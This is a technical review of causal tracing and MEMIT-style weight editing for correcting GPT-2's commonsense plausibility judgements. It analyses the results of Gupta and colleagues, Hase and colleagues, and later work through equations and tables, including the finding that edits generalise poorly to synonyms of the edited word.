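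A successful edit would probably produce a high AIE wherever the researchers applied it. MEMIT-style editing changes the MLP weights so that the usual activations at a chosen token produce a vector that leads to the desired answer. In this experiment, the researchers chose the verb and edited layers 6 to 8. Adding noise to the verb changes the activations, so the edited weights no longer produce the right vector and the correction fails. Restoring the clean state at the verb restores both the vector and the answer. The high AIE confirms that the edit works through the verb's position, but it doesn't show how the model judged such statements before the edit.

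To test whether the location mattered, the researchers could have made equally successful edits at a position or layer with a low AIE in the original trace. If the AIE had risen just as much there, the second trace would only have shown where the edit was made.

Gupta and colleagues inferred from the untrained and base-finetuned models that strong performance goes with strong causal patterns. The repair-finetuned model counts against a simple reading of that first experiment. Repair-finetuning raised the model's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) on these statements from 77.12% to 90.16%, but its trace hardly changed. A model can therefore get many more judgements right without depending more on a single state at the verb.

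### Whether tracing finds the best layer to edit

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit. They used GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at every layer, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and ran ROME separately at nine layers. If tracing is a good guide, an edit should work better at layers where the fact has a large tracing effect.

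Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the increase in the probability of the new answer as a fraction of the largest possible increase:

$$\frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{new}}) - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{new}})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{new}})}.$$

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the standard choice for ROME in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Edits are usually made within layers 4 to 9. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside those layers, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits within layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

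Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains. The table gives this share ($R^2$) for ROME, along with the results for the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, which measure generalization and specificity.

| Score to predict | Edit layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
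| Paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

The first row is less dramatic than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Most of the variation must therefore come from the last layer's failures, which leaves little for tracing to predict among the other layers. The paraphrase scores are a fairer test because neither tracing nor the choice of layer explains most of their variation. For those scores, tracing adds only 2.4 percentage points to what the choice of layer explains.

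Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing better predicts editing success on four tasks other than inserting a false fact. With a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, they made the model less likely to answer "Spain", more likely to answer "Spain", or likely to give the answer it had produced under noise. In the fourth task, called fact forcing, they trained it to answer "Spain" even with noise on the subject, which closely imitates causal tracing. They ran all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of finetuning. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation in rewrite scores, and the largest gain came from fact forcing. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting states to zero instead of restoring them.

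Causal tracing can still be useful for editing. Hase et al. note that it correctly identified the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They tested individual facts, whereas Meng et al. and Gupta et al. used averages to choose layers for a whole set of facts. An average could identify a generally good region even if individual traces add nothing. Hase et al. recommend always editing an early-to-middle MLP layer and ignoring the individual traces.

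They also warn that their results may not extend beyond simple facts or to models larger than GPT-J. Nobody appears to have run the same item-by-item test on plausibility judgements. One result from Gupta and colleagues hints that the outcome would be similar. Their best object edits to GPT-2 XL on PEP3k used layers 3 to 5, although the AIE for the object peaked at layer 12.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

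Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. Because the layers' outputs are summed, a large enough addition at one layer might override the outputs of several others.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a more specific explanation. The second matrix of an MLP layer, $W_{\text{out}}$, maps the layer's activations to a shorter vector, from 3,072 numbers to 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model. At least three quarters of the dimensions of that model's activation space therefore have no effect on the output. The explanation involves two perpendicular directions in the activation space. The activations for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ along the first, $v_{\text{disc}}$, but $W_{\text{out}}$ discards the difference. They are the same along the second, $v_{\text{dorm}}$, but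 a change along it would alter the model's answer. Neither direction normally helps the model to tell the two landmarks apart.

Combining them into a single direction, $v = (v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}})/\sqrt{2}$, creates a connection. Suppose a researcher takes the Colosseum prompt, with activations $x_B$, and gives it the Eiffel Tower's value along $v$, from activations $x_A$. The layer's output then changes by

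$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(v_{\text{disc}}^\top (x_A - x_B)\big)\, W_{\text{out}} v_{\text{dorm}}.$$

The first factor reads the difference between the landmarks from the direction that the layer ignores, and the second turns it into a change that affects the answer. The intervention therefore creates a path through the layer that the model was not using.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. Changing the activations along them often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to zero. Replacing all of a layer's activations also had a negligible effect, which suggests that the layer did not carry the fact. They also showed that ROME's weight changes are approximately equivalent to a closely related intervention across a wide range of middle layers. ROME can therefore succeed in a layer even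 if the layer does not carry the original fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues observed.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about a different behaviour, truthfulness, and a different component, attention heads (the separate units within a model's attention layers). They tried to make the answers of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads, more truthful. An earlier method had picked out 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, and changing these with that method's own edits worked far better than changing 16 random ones. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each location, the random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both nearly matched finetuning across all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that worked equally well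 alone. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores.

These experiments weaken a common argument in this literature, that a successful edit in a certain layer shows the knowledge was there, although they did not involve commonsense plausibility and Wang and Veitch did not edit MLP layers. For "soil absorbs oil", a successful edit to the early MLP layers shows that those layers can change the model's judgement. Showing that the model normally relies on them requires other evidence. The best available evidence is the traces before editing, which have all the problems that base-finetuning brings.

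### Evidence from newer models

Researchers still disagree about how much to trust causal tracing. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for locating and changing behaviour in language models, calls the family of methods that includes causal tracing the gold standard for localization. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring knowledge edits, reports that the location can depend on the wording. Tracing located layers 16, 12 and 20 for three prompts about the Eiffel Tower, all with Paris as the intended answer, and layers 18 and 14 for two prompts about the Space Needle. These few examples suggest that a single-layer peak is too precise to take literally. The location may also depend on wording for plausibility statements, since "soil absorbs oil" and "oil soaks into soil" order the words differently, which changes which states can contain which information.

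The broader pattern for facts seems to recur in newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including Qwen and Dream. Dream is a masked diffusion model, which generates text by filling in hidden words instead of always writing from left to right. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the early-to-middle MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, where attention dominated. This is close to what Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, although the early site begins lower in the network than "middle layers" might suggest.

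No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the commonsense traces on a current model. Repeating them would be worthwhile because recent models should be able to judge statements like "soil absorbs oil" from a prompt alone. Researchers could then trace the judgement without first training the model on True and False labels, so they would not need to work out what this base-finetuning had added.

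## Changing the weights: MEMIT and its commonsense version

Causal tracing identifies a word position and a range of layers to edit, but it doesn't provide the new weights. MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022 for editing facts about named things, computes those weights in two stages. It first searches for a hidden state that would make the model give the desired answer, then solves a least-squares problem to find weights that come close to producing that state. MEMIT_CSK, the commonsense version by Gupta and colleagues, keeps both stages but changes how researchers choose the word and layers to edit.

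### From a request to new weights

MEMIT changes only the second matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, in a few MLP layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, the range that severed tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues found that using more layers within this range improved efficacy, generalization and specificity, while editing late MLP layers or attention layers did considerably worse. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' later advice to edit early-to-middle MLP layers.

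Suppose the request is to judge "soil absorbs oil" True, and the edit is at the verb. Let $h_i^L$ be the hidden state at "absorbs" in the last of the chosen layers, $L$. MEMIT keeps all the weights fixed for now and looks for a vector $\delta_i$ that makes the right answer probable when added to this state:

$$z_i = h_i^L + \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log \mathbb{P}_{h_i^L + \delta}\,[\,y_i \mid x_j \oplus p_i\,].$$

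Here $p_i$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the desired answer, and each $x_j$ is one of $P$ random prefixes that MEMIT puts before the prompt so that the vector works in more than one context. In the original method, the prompt is an unfinished triple and $y_i$ is its new object. For plausibility judgments, the prompt is the whole statement and $y_i$ is True or False. The search uses gradient descent. For GPT-J, it takes 25 steps and limits $\delta_i$ to three quarters of the length of the original state.

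The result, $z_i$, is the target state. The model now has to produce it from its own weights. MEMIT goes through the chosen layers from the lowest to the highest, and at each layer $l$ it computes two vectors for every edit. The key $k_i^l$ is the set of activations that enters $W_{\text{out}}$ at the edit token, averaged over random prefixes. The residual $r_i^l$ is the amount that this layer should add:

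$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}.$$

If MEMIT is editing layers 6, 7 and 8, it first changes layer 6 to try to close a third of the gap between the current state and the target. It then runs the model again, because the change at layer 6 has altered everything above it. Next it changes layer 7 to try to close half of the remaining gap, and layer 8 to try to close the rest. If every change works as intended, each layer closes a third of the original gap.

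The change to the matrix at one layer is

$$\Delta W = R K^\top \left(C_0 + K K^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

- $\Delta W$ is the matrix that MEMIT adds to $W_{\text{out}}$ at this layer.
- $K$ contains the keys of the edits, one column per edit, and $K^\top$ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged.
- $R$ contains the residuals in the same order.
- $C_0$ summarizes the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text. It equals $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$, the average of each such key multiplied by itself, times a weight $\lambda$.
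- The exponent $-1$ means the matrix inverse.

The formula comes from treating the old weights $W_0$ as a solution to a least-squares problem. Suppose that pretraining left the layer with old keys $K_0$ and old values $M_0$, and that $W_0$ maps the former to the latter with the smallest total squared error. Then $W_0K_0K_0^\top = M_0K_0^\top$. MEMIT looks for weights that minimize the error on the old pairs and the new ones together. With $M$ for the new values, the condition becomes

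$$(W_0 + \Delta W)(K_0K_0^\top + KK^\top) = M_0K_0^\top + MK^\top.$$

Subtracting the first equation leaves $\Delta W(K_0K_0^\top + KK^\top) = (M - W_0K)K^\top$. The bracket on the right is $R$, the part of the new values that the old weights do not produce, and $K_0K_0^\top$ is $C_0$. The keys a model stored in pretraining are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C_0$ from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They set $\lambda$ to 15,000 for GPT-J. After MEMIT wrote 10,000 false facts into GPT-J at once, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the original in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompts were reworded.

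### How far one edit reaches

With a single edit, the formula becomes simple enough to show what MEMIT does to other statements. Write $k$ for the key of the edit, $r$ for its residual and $q = k^\top C_0^{-1} k$. The change in the layer's output for the edited input, and for some other input with key $k'$, is

$$\Delta W\,k = \frac{q}{1+q}\,r, \qquad \Delta W\,k' = \frac{k^\top C_0^{-1} k'}{1+q}\,r.$$

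The first expression is always less than $r$, so the layer always falls short of its target change. If $q$ is 4, it achieves 80% of that change. Multiplying $\lambda$ by four reduces $q$ to 1 and the percentage to 50%. This matches the tests by Meng and colleagues, in which raising $\lambda$ steadily improved specificity and lowered efficacy.

The second expression concerns generalizations more directly. Every other input receives the same vector $r$, scaled by how much its key overlaps with the key of the edit. An edit about birds follows this rule for both sparrows and penguins, because the formula contains no information about classes or their exceptions. Later layers can still respond differently to the added vector, because the rest of the sentence differs.

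$C_0$ determines which similarities count, because it penalizes changes in directions that are common among ordinary keys. MEMIT therefore puts most of the change into directions that ordinary text seldom uses. Reddy and Kuo, who edited facts about household objects, describe MEMIT with a simpler penalty on the overall size of $\Delta W$. That version would replace $C_0$ with a multiple of the identity matrix and protect all directions equally, so it would lose much of the original formula's extra protection for directions that ordinary text uses often.

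The shortfall can be large in practice. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) reports a test in which one pass of MEMIT made the new answer the model's top choice in 87% of cases, and a second pass raised this to 98%. Something similar seems to happen with plausibility. In one experiment on GPT-2 Large, Gupta and colleagues stopped the search for $\delta_i$ as soon as the right label reached a chosen probability. A probability of 0.7 is enough for a True or False verdict, so stopping there should have corrected nearly every error if the new weights had reproduced the target state. It corrected only 54%. With a threshold of 0.9, or with no threshold, the figure was 91%. The search has to continue well past the point where the verdict changes, because the new weights reproduce only part of the change it finds.

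When several edits share a key but need different values, the layer cannot satisfy them all. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, wrote 100 facts into each of several models, once with 100 different subjects and once with "John Smith" as the subject of every fact. The key at the last subject token depends only on the subject and the text before it, so the John Smith facts all had the same key but needed different values. With the shared subject, MEMIT's success rate fell from 100% to 27% in GPT-J and from 99% to 38% in Llama-3-8B. Ten facts about one subject were enough to lower the success rate below 50%. Keys that were similar but not identical also harmed editing. Computing one shared value for all the facts about a subject raised success to 51% in GPT-J and 71% in Llama-3-8B.

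Plausibility edits are prone to this problem. PEP3k has only 450 nouns, so among a few hundred corrections, many are almost certain to share a subject. One correction may require the model to label "a man swallows a paintball" True, and another may require it to label "a man hugs an ant" False. The two corrections are logically compatible, but they have nearly the same key at the word "man" and push the model toward opposite labels.

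### The edit token and the layer windows

Gupta and colleagues made two changes to MEMIT. The first lets the edit token be the last token of the subject, the verb or the object. In a model that reads from left to right, the key at the verb depends on the subject and the verb, and the key at the object depends on the whole statement. Editing at a later token therefore makes the key more specific. This should also reduce the number of colliding edits, although nobody has measured the distances between keys for plausibility statements.

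The second change concerns the layers. Gupta and colleagues describe MEMIT's rule as taking the layer with the highest average indirect effect (AIE) and the four layers before it. (This tidies up the original, which used six layers in GPT-J and chose them by the size of the gap in the severed trace.) Such a window ignores whatever lies above the peak. They therefore also considered the window with the highest average AIE. Their worked example assumes a ten-layer model with these effects at the last verb token:

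| Layer | AIE | Mean AIE of the five layers that start here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.4 | – |
| 8 | 0.3 | – |
| 9 | 0.2 | – |
| 10 | 0.0 | – |

The paper's list has an eleventh value, also zero, which makes no difference. The effect peaks at layer 5, so MEMIT's rule selects layers 1 to 5. Their effects add up to 1.1, a mean of 0.22. The highest mean, 0.38, is for layers 4 to 8, which include the strong effects on both sides of the peak.

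MEMIT_CSK adds this window to a list of candidates that also includes MEMIT's own window, windows of three layers instead of five, and neighbouring windows one layer up or down. For object edits, the list also includes the first few layers, because the object trace has a small early peak. The researchers tried the candidates with different learning rates and kept the setting with the highest F1 score on the edit validation set.

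The moving average mattered less than the description suggests, and trying many windows helped more than any rule for predicting the right one. In GPT-2 XL on PEP3k, none of the three best-performing windows had the highest average. The subject edit did best with layers 1 to 5, the same window that MEMIT uses. The verb edit did best with layers 6 to 8, one layer above the three-layer window with the highest average. The object edit, as noted earlier, did best with layers well below its peak.

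The following table compares the two methods on the edit validation set. MEMIT always edits at the subject, and for MEMIT_CSK the table gives the best result among the three tokens.

| Dataset | Model | MEMIT layers | MEMIT F1 | MEMIT_CSK token and layers | MEMIT_CSK F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3k | GPT-2 Large | 4–8 | 88.53 | verb, 4–8 | 93.78 |
| PEP3k | GPT-2 XL | 1–5 | 90.51 | verb, 6–8 | 95.09 |
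| 20Q | GPT-2 Large | 1–5 | 85.31 | object, 1–3 | 87.09 |
| 20Q | GPT-2 XL | 1–3 | 90.32 | subject, 2–6 | 92.31 |

On PEP3k the improvement came from the choice of token. For GPT-2 Large the layers are identical in both columns, and for GPT-2 XL the wider search found no better layers for the subject than MEMIT's own. For GPT-2 XL on 20Q the token stayed the same, so the gain of 1.99 points came from the choice of layers and the other settings. There MEMIT_CSK corrected slightly fewer errors than MEMIT (about 102 of 128 compared with 108) but turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones (13 compared with 29).

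The gains are modest, at about 14 of 306 statements on PEP3k and 10 of 507 on 20Q for GPT-2 XL. The comparison also favours MEMIT_CSK, because it was tested with more settings and the table reports the best one, which was chosen and scored on the same statements. Scoring the chosen settings on new statements would be fairer.

### Results on the edit set

Gupta and colleagues carried the chosen settings over to the edit set and called success there configuration generalization. The practical reason for the test is that nobody wants to search through layers and learning rates again for each new batch of corrections. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

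| Method | PEP3k F1 | PEP3k efficacy | PEP3k relapse | 20Q F1 | 20Q efficacy | 20Q relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 76.47 | 0 | 0 | 75.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair-finetuning, early stop | 80.93 | 50.83 | 9.82 | 77.36 | 30.97 | 7.80 |
| Repair-finetuning, fixed epochs | 56.89 | 98.89 | 55.25 | 48.02 | 88.63 | 64.96 |
| Edit at subject | 84.72 | 77.22 | 12.98 | 86.46 | 65.73 | 6.90 |
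| Edit at verb | 91.90 | 88.33 | 7.00 | 79.03 | 35.91 | 7.11 |
| Edit at object | 86.69 | 72.78 | 8.97 | 88.09 | 76.60 | 8.21 |

Efficacy is the share of initially misjudged statements that an edit corrects, while relapse is the share of initially correct judgements that it spoils. The percentages for PEP3k imply that the model first misjudged 360 statements and judged 1,171 correctly. The verb edit corrected 318 of the 360 and spoiled 82 of the 1,171, a net gain of 236. Early-stopped repair-finetuning corrected 183 and spoiled 115, a net gain of 68. Although the verb edit's relapse rate was only 7%, it spoiled about one correct judgement for every four errors it fixed.

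The edit requests were the statements in the edit set that the model had misjudged, together with their correct labels. Efficacy therefore measures whether the model retained the corrections it was given, and relapse measures the harm to uncorrected statements. Neither measures whether the model learned anything about soil, oil or absorption that would help it judge a new statement, so an F1 score of 91.90 does not mean that the edited model would judge about 92% of unseen statements correctly.

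On PEP3k, the verb edit kept its advantage on the new statements. The subject edit, which uses the same layers as plain MEMIT, scored 84.72 there, about 7 points below the verb edit, compared with about 5 points below on the validation set. On 20Q, the subject edit scored higher than the object edit on the validation set (92.31 against 91.12), and the object edit scored higher only on the edit set (88.09 against 86.46). Following the paper's procedure of picking the token in advance would therefore have meant choosing the subject and scoring 86.46. The paper's text reports a validation gain of 17.58 points for the object edit, but its table lists that gain under the subject edit.

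### The comparison with repair-finetuning

Repair-finetuning with a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data) has the worst result in the table. The same settings had given F1 scores of 90.16 on PEP3k and 85.71 on 20Q on the validation set. On the edit set, they left GPT-2 XL worse than before any repair, and slightly below chance on 20Q.

Gupta and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The figures suggest that GPT-2 XL may have partly learned to reverse its earlier verdicts. On PEP3k it corrected 99% of its errors but also reversed 55% of its correct verdicts, whereas giving every statement the same label would have corrected only some of the errors. Repair-finetuning seems to have trained only on statements the model had misjudged, and a model can fit those perfectly by reversing every earlier verdict.

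Reusing the validation settings on the edit set also gave the model much more training. PEP3k has 70 errors in the validation set and 360 in the edit set, so with the same batch size and ten epochs on each, the model received about five times as many weight updates on the edit set. Keeping the number of updates fixed, rather than the number of epochs, might have transferred better, so part of the collapse probably comes from how the baseline was set up. MEMIT has no comparable problem because its formula balances all the edits against $C_0$ in one calculation.

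Finetuning with early stopping is the stronger baseline. The researchers trained for up to ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest F1 score on the edit set itself. This gave finetuning an advantage over the edits, which used settings fixed in advance. Even so, the best edits of GPT-2 XL beat it by 10.97 points on PEP3k and 10.73 on 20Q. The 20Q margin would be 9.10 if the edit token were the subject, which is the choice the validation results favor.

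The paper's abstract gives these two figures for "GPT-2 Large and XL", and its conclusion claims an advantage of more than 10% for both models, but the figures are for GPT-2 XL alone. In GPT-2 Large, the verb edit scored 89.08 on PEP3k and early-stopped finetuning scored 80.92. On 20Q, the object edit scored 84.61 and finetuning scored 76.45. Editing still has a clear advantage in GPT-2 Large, but at 8.16 points on both datasets it is smaller than the paper claims.

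All three kinds of edit gain 10.54 to 15.43 points over the unrepaired model, not over repair-finetuning, as another sentence in the paper states. On 20Q, the verb edit beats early-stopped finetuning by 1.67 points in GPT-2 XL and by less than one point in GPT-2 Large. On PEP3k, the subject and object edits of GPT-2 Large score lower than early-stopped finetuning, at 79.36 and 77.65. Finetuning also beat the best edit of GPT-2 Large on both validation sets, by 95.75 to 93.78 and by 91.32 to 87.09. The case for editing depends on how well its settings transfer and on choosing a suitable token.

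Later work suggests that finetuning could have done better. MEMIT protects existing behaviour through $C_0$, whereas a model finetuned only on its errors has no comparable protection. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) provides some by adding random facts that should stay the same to the training data. It also adds rough paraphrases of the edits, and reports results competitive with specialized editing methods. Gupta and colleagues could have added the statements from base-finetuning in the same way. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute finetuning's poor reputation to the practice of training on one edit until it succeeds and then moving to the next. They get much better results by training in ordinary epochs with small batches and by choosing better which weights to train. Repair-finetuning already used epochs and batches, so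 of these changes only the choice of weights might have helped it. None of these methods appears to have been compared with MEMIT_CSK on PEP3k or 20Q.

Relapse also misses some kinds of damage because it counts only True or False verdicts on statements from the same dataset. When Meng and colleagues finetuned one layer of GPT-J on 10,000 facts, 99.4% of the edits succeeded, but the model's text became highly repetitive. MEMIT left the text nearly as varied as before when all the edits were made together. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, using 2,000 facts, and found that the model's answers about neighbouring subjects kept getting worse. Gupta and colleagues hope that users will one day correct a model's common sense as they go along, which would require many edits in sequence.

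### What the choice of token suggests

The best token on the edit set was the verb for PEP3k and the object for 20Q, in both GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues offer no rule for predicting which token will be best, and say that a single best position, if there is one, needs further investigation.

Subject edits never gave the best results there, but they still corrected 77% of the errors on PEP3k and 66% on 20Q in GPT-2 XL. The state at the subject cannot contain the model's judgment of the whole statement, so these edits must work by changing the information about the subject that later positions receive. The judgment depends on contributions from several words, and a large enough change to one of them can reverse it.

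An object edit can work more directly when the object is the last word before the label, because it then changes the position from which the model predicts True or False. The edit could make "True" more likely for that one statement without changing the model's information about soil and oil. But closeness to the label can't be the only factor, because the object edit didn't also do better on PEP3k, where it corrected 73% of the errors and the verb edit corrected 88%.

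The verbs may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues chose concrete verbs for PEP3k, such as "swallow" and "hug", which narrowly limit what can follow. After reading "a man swallows", a model can already have information about how large a plausible object would be. Many questions in a guessing game use general verbs, as in "furnishings make noise" or "birds have wings", and "furnishings make" gives a model little information about what comes next. This would explain why the verb edit corrected only 36% of GPT-2 XL's errors on 20Q and 33% of GPT-2 Large's. Colliding keys could produce the same pattern if a few general verbs recur throughout 20Q and make the keys at the verb too similar.

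Research on facts has also moved beyond editing only at the subject. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) argues that the usual account of how models recall facts neglects what they know about the relation, and proposes edits that focus on the relation instead. For commonsense statements, sorting the errors in both datasets by verb would help test whether general verbs are the problem. If they are, the verb edit should fail on the PEP3k statements that contain them and succeed on the 20Q statements with concrete verbs. Comparing the distances between keys in the two groups would then show whether collisions were responsible.

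## Whether an edit reaches paraphrases, synonyms and reasons

After base-finetuning, GPT-2 XL classifies the statement "furnishings make noise" as true, though 20Q labels it False. An edit can correct this, and the efficacy scores on the edit set suggest that most such corrections work if the edit token is well chosen. But if the model has learned something about furnishings, it should also classify "furnishings produce noise" as false and still classify "computers make noise" as true. Gupta and colleagues built the PROBE SET to test whether edits meet both conditions.

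### The statements and their variants

The PROBE SET starts from the statements in the edit set that GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL both misjudged, 265 from PEP3k and 381 from 20Q. For each statement, GPT-3 wrote up to five variants of most kinds, plus a two-step chain of reasons. The researchers filtered out badly formatted output and checked some of the rest by hand. These are examples for "furnishings make noise":

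| Kind of variant | Example | Verdict that counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subject | "Computers make noise" | Same as before the edit |
| Unrelated object | "Furnishings make color" | Same as before the edit |
| Synonym of the subject | "Fixtures make noise" | False |
| Synonym of the verb | "Furnishings produce noise" | False |
| Synonym of the object | "Furnishings make sound" | False |
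| Paraphrase | "Furniture can be noisy" | False |
| Reasons | "Furnishings are inanimate objects"; "Inanimate objects cannot make noise" | True |

Gupta and colleagues edited only the original statements and kept all the variants (8,373 for PEP3k and 11,989 for 20Q) for testing. They used the layers and learning rates that had worked best on the edit validation set.

### Results for GPT-2 XL

The table compares the edit token that corrected the most targets on each dataset with the two finetuning baselines. All figures are percentages.

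| Dataset | Method | Targets corrected | Unrelated neighbours unchanged | Paraphrases correct | Reasons accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3k | No repair | 0 | 100 | 33.64 | 31.13 |
| PEP3k | Finetuning, early stop | 39.63 | 77.09 | 39.91 | 55.66 |
| PEP3k | Finetuning, fixed epochs | 99.62 | 25.89 | 68.70 | 62.26 |
| PEP3k | Edit at verb | 87.92 | 58.15 | 37.41 | 31.13 |
| 20Q | No repair | 0 | 100 | 33.70 | 39.38 |
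| 20Q | Finetuning, early stop | 21.52 | 86.95 | 38.27 | 35.41 |
| 20Q | Finetuning, fixed epochs | 79.27 | 38.37 | 60.20 | 40.72 |
| 20Q | Edit at object | 72.18 | 84.25 | 47.87 | 41.90 |

On PEP3k, the verb edit corrected 233 of the 265 targets but changed about 42% of the verdicts on unrelated neighbours. It barely improved the model's judgements of paraphrases. The model judged 445 of the 1,323 paraphrases correctly before the edit and 495 afterwards. It accepted 165 of the 530 reasons both times, though not necessarily the same 165. Early-stopped finetuning corrected fewer than half as many targets but did slightly better on paraphrases and much better on reasons.

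The object edit on 20Q gave more encouraging results. It corrected 275 of the 381 targets, left 84% of the unrelated neighbours unchanged and raised the paraphrase score by 14 points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that MEMIT_CSK generalizes across related statements and that its improvements are balanced. That conclusion fits this edit, but it is generous for the verb edit on PEP3k.

Finetuning for a fixed number of epochs gave the highest paraphrase scores, but these scores fit the earlier suspicion that the model had partly learned to reverse its verdicts. A model that reversed every verdict on PEP3k would score 66% on paraphrases and 69% on reasons. The finetuned model scored 69% on paraphrases and 62% on reasons, and it changed its verdict on about three quarters of the unrelated neighbours.

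### The slot effect

Gupta and colleagues noticed that an edit works poorly on synonyms of the word where they made it. This is the most informative result in the PROBE SET, but averages over all the variants hide it. The table shows the result for GPT-2 XL on PEP3k, in percent. The first three columns of figures give correct verdicts on synonyms, and the last two give unchanged verdicts on unrelated neighbours.

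| Edit token | Subject synonym | Verb synonym | Object synonym | Unrelated subject | Unrelated object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 21.01 | 23.45 | 23.30 | 100 | 100 |
| Subject | 27.75 | 56.83 | 58.67 | 81.21 | 64.15 |
| Verb | 57.36 | 34.47 | 71.05 | 59.24 | 57.06 |
| Object | 57.52 | 54.35 | 27.86 | 58.11 | 57.82 |

After an object edit, the model judges 57.52% of the subject synonyms and 54.35% of the verb synonyms correctly, but only 27.86% of the object synonyms, which is less than five points above the unedited model. In the running example, an edit at "noise" would usually carry over to "fixtures make noise" but not to "furnishings make sound". In all twelve combinations of two models, two datasets and three edit tokens, the lowest synonym score is for the word that the edit used.

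The model judged 58.67% of the object synonyms correctly after a subject edit and 27.86% of the same sentences after an object edit. Poor synonyms can't explain this difference, because every edit was tested on the same list of variants. Some of the synonyms may be hard for GPT-2, since GPT-3 was allowed to use a "hyponym or similar word" and produced some rare words, such as "appurtenances" for "furnishings".

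The way MEMIT changes the weights does explain it. For a single edit with key $k$, the formulas in the previous section imply that an input with key $k'$ receives a fixed fraction $s$ of the change that the edited input receives:

$$\Delta W\,k' = s\,\Delta W\,k, \qquad s = \frac{k^\top C_0^{-1} k'}{k^\top C_0^{-1} k}.$$

Suppose the edit is at "furnishings". Later words can't affect the key there, so $s = 1$ and the layer adds the same vector whether the sentence continues "make noise", "produce noise" or "make color". If "fixtures" replaces "furnishings", the key changes and $s$ can be much smaller. Dong and colleagues found that their John Smith facts all shared a key, and that the distance between keys grew as the subjects diverged.

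When the edit is made at "noise", earlier words can affect the key. But the edited layers are early ones, and early layers in the model that Geva and colleagues studied responded mostly to wording. The key at "noise" therefore probably stays similar after "fixtures make", while the key at "sound" is too different for the edit to take effect.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured how much a subject's key changes when its name is rephrased. They took 100 samples from CounterFact, had a language model write ten rephrasings of each subject, and compared the keys in Llama-2. Their measure, whitened similarity, is the product $k^\top C^{-1}k'$ in the fraction above, rescaled so that the original key scores 1. Rephrasings generally scored below 0.4, and some were no closer than random keys. An edit that changes the continent of "Slovenia" could therefore fail when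 the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia". Keys for different subjects could also overlap, as with Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant.

The unrelated neighbours in the PROBE SET show the other side of this. After a subject edit on PEP3k, 81% of verdicts stayed the same when an unrelated word replaced the subject, but only 64% did when the subject stayed and the object changed. So "computers make noise" is safer from an edit at "furnishings" than "furnishings make color" is. The object edit on 20Q shows the reverse, as it should: 92% of verdicts survived when the object changed and 76% when it stayed. A verb edit has no safe side, because both kinds of neighbour keep the verb, and on PEP3k both lost over 40% of their verdicts. (The object edit of GPT-2 XL on PEP3k is an exception, with almost equal damage on both sides.)

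These results suggest that the edit attaches to a word's internal state rather than to a concept. If "noise" and "sound" both activated a single representation of sound-making in GPT-2's edited layers, and the edit had changed the model's response to that representation, the correction should have applied to both words. The results don't show that the model's original knowledge depends on particular words, because the words might converge on a shared representation in later layers, which MEMIT_CSK doesn't change. Early-stopped finetuning, which doesn't write at a chosen word, scores similarly on subject, verb and object synonyms in PEP3k (34%, 38% and 39%), so the slot effect probably comes from the editing method.

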